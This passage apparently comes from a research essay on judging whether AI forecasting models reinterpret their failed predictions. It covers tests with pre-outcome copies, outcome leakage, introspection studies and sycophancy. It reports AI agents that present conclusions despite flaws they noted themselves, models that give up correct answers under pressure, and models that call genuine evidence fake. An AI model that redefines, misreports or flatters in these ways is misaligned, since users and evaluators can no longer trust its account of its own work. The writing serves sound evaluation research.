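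| Forecast and result | Pre-outcome copies that count testers | Informed copies that count testers | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will release" | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 | +59 |
| "Will not release", if the model favours itself | 14 of 100 | 20 of 100 | +6 |
| "Will not release", if the model is lenient | 14 of 100 | 68 of 100 | +54 |

If the model favours itself, the two shifts differ by 53 points, with a standard error of about 8. If it's lenient, they differ by only 5 points, which could easily be chance. In both cases the reading changed after the outcome, so the forecast should still count as a miss. The distinction matters for the rest of the model's record, because favouring itself makes the model look better than it is, while leniency helps some forecasts and hurts others.

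Mirrored tests have been used before. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check in which a model gives the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. Christian and Mazor measured sycophancy in 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, by giving models both sides of the story and changing only which side the user called their own. Both models they tested tended to favour the user, and still did to some extent after seeing the answer of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it suited the user and 76% when it didn't.

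An evaluator could use this swap by telling half the informed copies that a different model made the forecast. If far fewer of those copies count testers, the model is favoring its own forecast and not just reading every forecast generously.

Writing "will not release" into the May conversation attributes a forecast to the model that it never made, and the surrounding reasoning may no longer fit. Using real low-probability forecasts avoids both problems. A 20% chance of a release is the same forecast as an 80% chance of no release, so the forecast about the rival product in the studio owner's conversation would serve as the opposite case.

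### When a copy isn't really from May

The test needs the model that made the forecast, but companies retire models or update them under the same name. Users of a chat service often can't reproduce its hidden instructions or stored memories either. It's safest for the evaluator to question the pre-outcome copies in May and save their answers. They should ask about several borderline cases, because nobody knows then which one will matter.

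If the original model is no longer available, a newer one may read "release" differently, and its training data may include the outcome. Telling it to forget the outcome doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some afterwards, and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Models that obeyed should have done about equally well on both sets, but the instruction removed only 48% of their advantage on the questions whose answers they could have seen in training.

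The models' reasoning showed little sign of this. About 98% of the chains of thought that Li and colleagues checked did not refer to anything after the cutoff. A comparison on the same questions from late 2024 points to leaked knowledge, though the later questions might have been harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended earlier. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

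*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to check for such knowledge. The evaluator asks what happened, gives no background, and lets the model answer "unknown". In one example, a model that had been shown no financial documents put a 97% probability on Amazon's capital spending having risen in the third quarter of 2020, which it had. A copy can't serve as a pre-outcome copy if it confidently gives the right answer about what the company did on 30 June. One that answers "unknown" is more promising, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that it might still contain information its answers don't reveal.

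Search can also reveal the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages on about 390 forecasting questions, using date filters to exclude anything published after each question opened. Google still returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google found a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A model's Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.11 when it had pages that leaked strong clues or the answer. Pre-outcome copies should therefore get saved versions of the pages that the model read in May, and no live search.

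The standard error of 6 points covers only chance differences between copies that got the same prompt, not differences caused by wording. "Would that count as a release?" and "Would the product be out?" could produce very different numbers, just as Vaccaro's variations on one anchoring experiment produced opposite results. The evaluator should write several wordings before seeing any answers and report the results for all of them. Telling the informed copies that the forecast failed can also bias their answers, because a sycophantic model may simply agree. The evaluator should tell some of them only what happened on 30 June.

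Outsiders can't use probes on most leading models because the companies don't give them access to the models' internals. They can only study behaviour, and Arcuschin and colleagues caution that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it. The copies can show that the reading of the forecast changed once the outcome was known, which is enough to score the forecast but not to establish whether the model was trying to mislead anyone in July.

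## The case that the model had no settled meaning

If we accuse a model of reinterpreting its prediction, we assume that its words had a definite meaning when it wrote them in May. A sceptic can reject that assumption, because perhaps nothing in the model determined whether "will release" meant a release to customers or to testers.

### Twenty questions without an object

The argument comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The person asks it to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and check each question against it. The chatbot instead makes each answer consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object, and fewer objects fit as the game goes on. When the person gives up and asks what the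 object was, the chatbot names one that still fits. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

On this view, a forecast resembles the chatbot's answers before the reveal. The words "will release" could refer to a public launch or a launch to testers, and the model could write them without choosing between the two. When the user asks in July what the forecast meant, the model names a meaning just as the chatbot would name an object at the reveal. An apology such as "I meant customers, and I was wrong" is no more trustworthy, because it also reports a choice that the model may never have made. Both replies are new text, written to fit a conversation that now includes the outcome.

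Shanahan and colleagues wouldn't call the July account a lie either. They think of a chatbot as playing a character, and argue that it has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense. They wrote in 2023, mainly about models without the extra training that turns them into assistants.

### Checking for a hidden choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models really choose a number when told to think of one. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had chosen a number, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to 1, even if it favoured some numbers over others, because exactly one yes is correct for any choice. For 11 of the models, which answered no almost every time,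 the total was below 0.05.

A total close to 1 doesn't prove that a model chose a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions about an object it was supposed to have in mind, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, after about 75 questions on average. But it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games when the researchers told it the object at every step. This weakens the evidence for the sceptic, because most of the contradictions probably had a cause other than not having an object in mind.

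In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and the text determines the model's internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. When the text itself stated a secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Once they had written down a choice, they stuck to it and explained it as though they had had reasons all along. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed.

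The sceptic's argument fails if the model made a private note. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a model that sees only the public conversation can't reliably keep a secret word. If two words fit the game so far and the player guesses a letter that appears in only one of them, the model has the same input whichever word is supposed to be the secret. It therefore has the same chance of saying yes in both cases, and can't be reliably right in both.

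They then stopped games partway through and asked the model for its word. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the secret was that word or one of several others that fitted. Four open models confirmed their own word and rejected the others in only 2% to 12% of games. When the models could keep their private reasoning from one turn to the next, this rose to between 82% and 98%. But in a game where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four passed the same test only 16% of the time, even with its reasoning.

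A saved chain of thought from May can serve as a private record of what "release" meant. Chat services normally discard this reasoning between turns, so the model may not have it in July, but an evaluator with the logs would have it.

### Explanations that fit the occasion

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no way to read anything aloud. People often describe their own poem-writing this way, and Gemini had learned from text that people wrote.

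Confessions can be just as conventional. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write*, six models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and models often attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, the models then learned the correct matches and had to explain their choices.

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user, which no other model did. Yet when the models got no background about the answers, it was the least accurate and the most confident. It was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and mentioned stereotypes in only 18 of 96 explanations.

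Some of this contrast is to be expected, because a model that makes more mistakes has more of them to explain. But GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek, at 25%, and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. The harshness of a model's self-criticism seems to have depended more on its style than on its errors. The evidence is thin, since the study used three texts, the contrast rests mainly on DeepSeek, and counting a word doesn't show that it was used as self-criticism. Each session was also separate, so DeepSeek couldn't apply its diagnosis in later ones.

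The study's low rate of excuses, 4 in 603 sessions, also calls for caution, because in 83 of the 219 sessions without background, models matched all three authors correctly and had no mistake to excuse. Still, a thoughtful apology in July is not evidence that the model has remembered what it meant, or that its next forecast will be better.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tested whether a model can distinguish what it meant to say from what somebody else wrote for it.

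Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Normally, the model apologized and said it was an accident.

He then repeated the conversation with one change. He had recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented "bread". He added this pattern to the model's activity as it processed the sentence, before the point where he had filled in the word. The model was now less likely to apologize. Sometimes it said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

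Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern only after the filled-in word, while the model was processing his question. The written conversation was identical each time, so a model that relied only on the words should have kept apologizing. Opus 4.1 was evidently also using traces of what it had been about to write.

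Those traces could still be available in July if the company has kept the same model and gives it the whole conversation. A model's internal activity for a passage depends on that passage and the text before it, so the same model will recompute the same activity when it processes the May conversation again, and later messages can't change it. However, Lindsey tested only the next turn, not a question asked weeks later.

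The invented reasons show that part of an explanation can draw on the model's earlier state while the rest is made up. Lindsey's interference made "bread" seem intended, but the model never mentioned it. In one run, the model noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. An evaluator should therefore treat "I meant testers" and "because software companies usually start with testers" as separate claims, since the first could be true even if the second is invented.

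Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In another test, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Recognizing a word one was about to say is also much simpler than recalling whether one meant "release" to include a launch to testers. The experiment refutes the claim that a model's account of its intentions is always just a fresh reading of the transcript, but it gives an evaluator little reason to trust any particular account.

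### When choices and reports share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model for signs that its account of itself is faithful. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine one of them would buy. Each character had hidden preferences about five features, including noise and price. They trained the model only on examples of choices and did not train it to describe the preferences behind them.

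In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each feature, and compared its answers with the weights its choices implied. Early in training, its choices already correlated well with the characters' preferences (0.82), but its reported weights correlated poorly with those its choices implied (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model learned to describe its preferences accurately long after it had learned to act on them.

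Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same character. Both chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of estimates were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The accurate reporters apparently relied more on the same parts of their added training for both tasks, as one would expect if their preferences were shaping their reports.

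The scores overlap too much to identify any individual model as faithful. The study also concerns preferences that training had built into the model, which last longer than the meaning of "release" in one conversation. Still, some reports do seem to come from the thing they describe, so the sceptic can't dismiss every July account without examining it.

### What a split among copies means

A conversation about a shopkeeper's stock strongly favours one reading of "release", which helps an evaluator interpret the forecast, whereas the guessing game deliberately leaves the number open. A model can also lean predictably towards an answer without having chosen it. With the randomness in its output turned almost all the way down, one version of GPT-4o said its number was 7 about 90% of the time when Huang and colleagues suggested it, though it hadn't secretly picked 7.

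Pre-outcome copies, which are fresh runs given only what the model had in May, measure this kind of leaning. Their answers are also new text, but the copies aren't given the outcome, so they can't fit their answers to it. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the May conversation was enough to settle what the prediction meant, whether or not the model ever decided on a meaning.

Suppose the evaluator asks 100 copies whether a launch to testers would count, and 55 say no and 45 say yes. Two copies picked at random would agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), about as often as two coin tosses match. The 95% confidence interval for the share saying no runs from about 45% to 64%, so the evaluator can't be sure which reading is more common. The forecast was ambiguous for this model, and its mistake in May was to word the forecast vaguely. In July, "My wording didn't settle that" would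 still be a better answer than "I meant testers", which is too definite.

If the copies split 95 to 5, two of them would agree 90.5% of the time, and the interval for the 95% share runs from about 89% to 98%. In that case, the model had a stable reading that excluded testers, and its July claim departs from that reading.

There is no natural cut-off between these cases, and the evaluator's settings can change the result. At the normal level of randomness, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 about 60% of the time rather than 90%. Lowering the randomness can make an ambiguous forecast look settled, so the copies should run at the same setting as the original.

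### Whose meaning counts

Copies of one model can consistently interpret a word differently from most people. Suppose 95 of 100 copies classify a launch to testers as a release, but nearly everyone who reads the shopkeeper's conversation without knowing the outcome says it isn't one. The shopkeeper relied on the ordinary meaning when he stopped ordering the old version, and he couldn't have known about the model's unusual reading.

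The evaluator should score the forecast by its public meaning, which is how a reasonable reader of the May conversation would have understood it. The copies instead help the evaluator judge whether the July account is honest.

| Pre-outcome copies | Outside readers | Score | The claim "I meant testers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 exclude testers | Exclude testers | Miss | A reinterpretation |
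| 95 of 100 count testers | Exclude testers | Miss | Probably honest, but the forecast was badly worded |
| 55 exclude testers, 45 count them | Divided | Leave it out, or average the two penalties | More definite than the model's reading in May |

If the copies disagree about what the forecast meant but the readers agree, the forecast still counts as a miss. Otherwise a model could avoid a bad score because its copies interpreted the forecast differently.

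A word's public meaning can differ from its dictionary meaning. The studio owner had asked about joining the test programme, so a reasonable reader of her conversation would count testers. If a user and a model agree at the start that "release" includes test versions, that agreement is also part of the public meaning, because both can see it.

This standard also works if the sceptic is right that the model had no meaning in mind. The evaluator then can't accuse the model of abandoning a meaning, but the shopkeeper still got a prediction from its words, and that prediction turned out to be false. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar concession about chatbots that can use tools such as email. They write that once role-play has real effects, the difference between acting and merely playing at it starts to look "a little moot".

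What the model meant by "release" matters more to someone assessing how much it understands about the company. If it consistently uses the word to include releases to testers, its 80% forecast came true in that sense. The evaluator can record this separately and tell the model to define the word next time, but the shopkeeper's forecast still counts as a miss.

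## Do models defend failed claims or give them up too easily?

People who want to fix what a forecast means in advance, or to question copies of the model, expect that a model may defend a failed forecast. But models might instead give up a claim as soon as anyone objects. Evaluators would then have to be suspicious of apologies, because a model that apologizes whenever it is challenged will also apologize for correct forecasts.

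A search found no experiment that measures how often models redefine their own failed predictions, so the evidence on both sides is indirect. It comes mostly from AI agents that do research, quizzes in which someone challenges a model's answer, and forecasts made with and without a piece of news.

### Finding the flaw and keeping the conclusion

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 research tasks each. The study kept the code, data, logs and final report from all 800 runs. An AI agent acting as judge then checked these files for 45 types of failure.

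The most common failure, seen in 82.5% of the runs, was that the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then delivered the same conclusion anyway. One agent compared a simple method of forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

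Two other runs come closer to reinterpretation. In one, an agent studying how batteries wear out predicted that the dominant cause would change with operating conditions. Its results showed that the loss of usable lithium dominated throughout. The agent then described the result as a shift between two processes that both use up lithium. This nearly changes what the prediction meant, but Fei and colleagues fault the agent for sticking to the wrong question and don't report that it claimed to have meant this kind of shift all along.

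The other agent claimed that research combining three particular technologies was still an emerging field. It wrote that the claim would be wrong if, among other things, more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three. Only about 0.67% did. The agent had defined its search terms so narrowly that the figure could never have come near half, so the prediction couldn't fail and would never need reinterpreting. The judge found hypotheses like this in 44.6% of the runs.

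These rates are rough. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the judge agreed with them fairly well overall, but Fei and colleagues give no separate figure for unfixed flaws and warn that this family of failures is hard to label. The agents also had limited time and text, so some may have run out of one or the other before they could make repairs. And when an agent has written down a damning criticism of its own work, leaving the flaw unfixed looks more like a failure to carry a correction from one document to another than a defence of the work.

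*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. In 68% of the runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They never updated a belief in 71%, and they revised a belief because a test had refuted it in only 26%.

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which are all old by now. The percentages also cover every run, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it, so it had no reason to change its mind. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine work such as setting up a molecular simulation, and less often (60%) when they had to form and test hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the agents' reasoning, including its own. The study is good evidence that these agents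 were careless with results, but weaker evidence that they resisted admitting they were wrong.

### When the evidence contradicts what a model knows

Researchers can more easily judge whether a model should have changed its answer if they control the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 questions about which genes are active in which cells and edited the data files. One version lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and another supported a different answer. They checked each edit with a statistic chosen beforehand, so they knew what an agent that relied on the data should do.

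In one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the file. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

When the evidence was missing, agents running on three Claude models said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence supported a different answer, they gave that answer 61% of the time and kept the original 30% of the time. A biologist might also trust a textbook over one odd data file but would probably mention the conflict, which most of the agents that kept the original answer did not do.

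Prior knowledge was a large part of the reason the Claude agents did not always follow the reversed evidence. They could answer 83% of the questions with no data at all. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, and they used it when they had no remembered answer.

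Each run started afresh, so the agents were holding on to prior knowledge, not to their own earlier claims. The study is therefore a poor guide to forecasts about a product launch, where there is no textbook knowledge to hold on to. It is more relevant to a model with a strong general belief, such as that software companies usually ship late.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tried something similar with altered laws of physics. In one simulated world, air resistance was proportional to speed to the power of 1.6 instead of to speed itself. An agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but reported the familiar proportional law because it was simpler. The choice had some basis, since the simpler law still predicted new data well enough to pass Chauhan's test. With an altered law of gravity, the agent found the unfamiliar exponent in four runs out of five. Chauhan had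 graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, including just two with unaltered laws for comparison, and drew no conclusion about whether prior knowledge caused the failures.

Forecasting models can also be slow to respond to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) asked six small models 203 questions from Metaculus, with and without a recent news item. They compared each change in a model's forecast with the Metaculus crowd's change over the same period. The models tended to change their forecasts too little, and even the best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 35% of the time.

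The crowd is an imperfect standard because its members could read far more than the short news excerpt the models received. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the ones people now ask for forecasts. The forecasts with and without the news came from separate prompts, so a model whose forecast changed too little was underrating the news rather than defending an earlier forecast it could see.

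Outside experiments, models also sometimes discount evidence. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was testing Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model refused to believe it was 2025 and accused him of trickery. By Karpathy's account, when he showed it articles and images from 2025, it called them AI-generated and pointed to details that supposedly proved they were fake. He had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool, and once he did, it accepted the date and apologized.

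Gemini denied the facts but did not reinterpret its claim. Some suspicion was reasonable because users can fake articles. But Gemini also reported signs of forgery in genuine articles, which suggests that it started from the conclusion.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found that during tests its models had been told were simulations, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

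### Giving up a correct answer

In other experiments, models seem far too easy to persuade. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write short arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. In a new session, each model answered the same question. When it answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer, without disclosing the source, and asked again.

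The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, while the least stable, Llama 3.1 8B, abandoned 97.3%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. The researchers avoided phrases like "I think you're wrong" to separate the effect of an argument from the pressure of a person disagreeing. That pressure alone can make models give up correct answers. In earlier work on sycophancy that Nikeghbal and colleagues review, models dropped many of them when the user merely asked, "Are you sure?"

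They then repeated the test, this time also telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no correct answers left to change, to 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

Some of this increase could be reasonable, because a model that learns it argued for a different answer last time has grounds to doubt that it can answer the question reliably. But the researchers didn't tell the model that they had ordered it to argue for the wrong answer. An evaluator who tells a model in July, "in another chat you said testers don't count", may get a concession for the same reason, even if the other chat wasn't a fair test.

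Nikeghbal and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

One of their seven models, GPT-5.1, behaved very differently in another experiment. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. In a simplified example, a model learns that Kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a Kitylu, so it concludes that Atool glows. It then learns that Atool is an exception. The words are invented, so the model can't rely on remembered facts.

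On problems of this kind, GPT-5.1 kept conclusions that the facts had overturned. It gave the right answer after 97% of the facts that supported its current conclusion, but after only 3.5% of those that overturned it. Yet in the exam experiment, the same model gave up 23.4% of its correct answers when it saw a bad argument.

The tasks differ a lot, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A fluent paragraph about history or medicine may influence a model more than a bare statement about Kitylus. Still, it makes little sense to call GPT-5.1 stubborn or easily swayed without describing the situation.

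### What tips a model one way or the other

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both patterns in a single model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Then they told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so they could choose its advice, and let Gemma change its answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the runs, and in the rest the researchers replaced it with "xx".

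When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Across all conditions, including those with agreeing advice or no advice, it switched 32.5% of the time with the answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

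At the same time, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. An adviser with 50% accuracy is useless on a question with two options. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless it had started out at least 77% confident.

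GPT-4o also stuck to its earlier answers when they were visible and overreacted to criticism. Both models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. If the result holds, a user who reopens the May conversation, where the forecast is visible to the model, may meet more resistance than one who starts a new chat and only describes the outcome.

Models may stick to a visible answer partly because they tend to repeat text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use software tools by writing commands. When the transcript contained a failed command and its error message, the models' most likely next output was exactly the same command in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, regardless of the error message.

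Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was merely copying the answer it was shown. They gave it a very easy task, choosing the even number out of two, and showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma gave up the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it was at least partly checking the answer against the question. Still, a model that restates its forecast in July may not be defending it, because text in a model's context makes similar text more likely.

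The source of an objection also matters, but less than which model receives it. When Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models arguments written by other models, 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed depended on which model was being challenged, and only 12% on which model had written the argument. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself had a more consistent effect. In both this experiment and the one by Kumaran and colleagues, models gave extra weight to text they took to be their own. Gemini 3 likewise accepted its own search results after rejecting Karpathy's articles, but that may simply be because search results are harder to fake.

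The wording and order of questions can also change the result. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues asked first whether the conclusion still held, and second whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact overturned the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly said the fact weakened it 95% of the time but withdrew the conclusion only 20% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because in ordinary English a weakened claim can still hold.

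But when the researchers reversed the order of the questions for some other models, the answers changed a lot. Gemma 4 31B's success rate at recognizing a weakening fact fell from 97% to 26%. Another Gemma model showed no bias towards supporting evidence in the original order but a clear bias in the reverse order. An evaluator could therefore get different answers by asking "Did the forecast fail?" before "What did you mean by 'release'?" rather than after it.

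The available answers matter for a similar reason. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose their original answer less than half as often after the evidence for it had disappeared. The option didn't help when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported an answer. A model that can only call its forecast right or wrong may defend it because it has no better choice, so the evaluator should also let it say that the wording was ambiguous.

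Models can also do better when asked to look for counterevidence. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples to find the rule. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and "any increasing numbers". All eleven models chose more triples that fitted their guess than triples that didn't. Prompts that encouraged them to test opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the models that reasoned before answering.

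Reasoning first sometimes helps by itself. In the exception problems, Qwen3-32B did 67 percentage points better with supporting facts than with contrary ones when it answered at once. When it reasoned first, the gap shrank to 1 point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and it still had a gap of 67 points. In the number game, reasoning made Qwen3-32B more successful but even less likely to test triples that contradicted its guess.

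### Concessions that mean nothing

An evaluator who looks only for defensiveness will give the highest score to a model that always concedes that it was wrong. In an invented example, two models have each made many forecasts, some of which failed and some of which came true. After every forecast, the user says, "That was a miss, wasn't it?", even when the forecast came true.

| | Agrees when the forecast failed | Agrees when the forecast came true | Difference |
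|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 75 points |

Model A admits more of its failures than Model B, but its admissions tell a user almost nothing because it is almost as likely to admit failure when its prediction was right. Model B sometimes defends failed claims, but a user can still learn a lot from its answers.

False concessions also distort the score. If a model wrongly agrees that a correct 80% forecast failed, and the evaluator believes it, the penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.64, whereas a successful reinterpretation of a failed forecast lowers the penalty. The studio owner from the earlier example would also be worse off if her model abandoned a correct forecast about the test programme because she sounded annoyed.

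The simplest check is to challenge some correct forecasts as well as failed ones. The evaluator can also test whether the model sticks to a concession when challenged from the other side. After the model concedes that its forecast was wrong, a second user could continue a copy of the conversation with "but testers had it, so surely you were right". If the model agrees again, neither reply is good evidence of what it meant in May.

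A concession can also be empty if the model accepts the criticism but keeps its conclusion. The research agents did this when they called a finding uninterpretable but still put it in the abstract. A forecasting model might admit that the product wasn't released, then advise the shopkeeper as though it had been. The evaluator has to look at what the model does after conceding, as with the confessions about the teenager's handwriting.

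### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure redefinition directly by having current models make several hundred forecasts in ordinary language about events that will be decided within a month or two. Before the outcomes are known, they would record how outside readers and copies of the models interpret each forecast.

Afterwards, the researchers would return to each conversation and randomly vary three things:

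- The model sees the forecast as its own, sees it as another model's, or sees only a summary of it.
- The user reports the outcome neutrally, calls the forecast a miss, or suggests an excuse.
- The user asks an open question about the forecast, or asks whether it was right or wrong.

The user would also sometimes say that a correct forecast had failed. People who don't know which version they are reading would then sort the replies into concessions, changes of meaning, excuses, denials and misreports. A change of meaning would count as reinterpretation only if it differed from what the copies had said beforehand.

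The variations would help separate the possible causes. Attributing some forecasts to another model would show, as in the earlier test with copies, whether models favour their own forecasts. If models are only going along with the user, they should rarely redefine a forecast until the user hints at an excuse, and they should often agree when the user calls a correct forecast a miss.

The experiment would need about 430 failed forecasts in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of telling a redefinition rate of 5% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. A null result would also be informative, because if none of 400 replies redefined a failed forecast, the true rate for forecasts of that kind would almost certainly be below 1%.

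## Do meanings agreed in advance survive the outcome?

Written criteria are meant to stop a forecaster from redefining a failed claim. Betting sites and scientists have used them for years, so we can check how well they work when somebody dislikes the result. Most of the evidence is about people rather than models.

On Polymarket, people bet cryptocurrency on questions with written rules. When a question ends, someone puts up a bond and proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else challenges it. A challenged outcome can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their UMA to the winners, which is meant to make voters choose the answer they expect others to find correct. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes these voters as anonymous traders who argue about outcomes in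 an online chatroom.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war with Russia was over. In May 2025, Polymarket asked whether he would wear one before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the answer would be "yes" if somebody photographed or filmed him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. People bet more than $200 million on the question.

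On 24 June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a buttoned shirt and trousers. Protos thought the jacket and trousers looked like the same fabric, though the cut was unusual. The BBC called the outfit a suit. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* lists Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* among the outlets that described it as a suit or something close to one. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that even a user-run Polymarket account posted that he had worn a suit.

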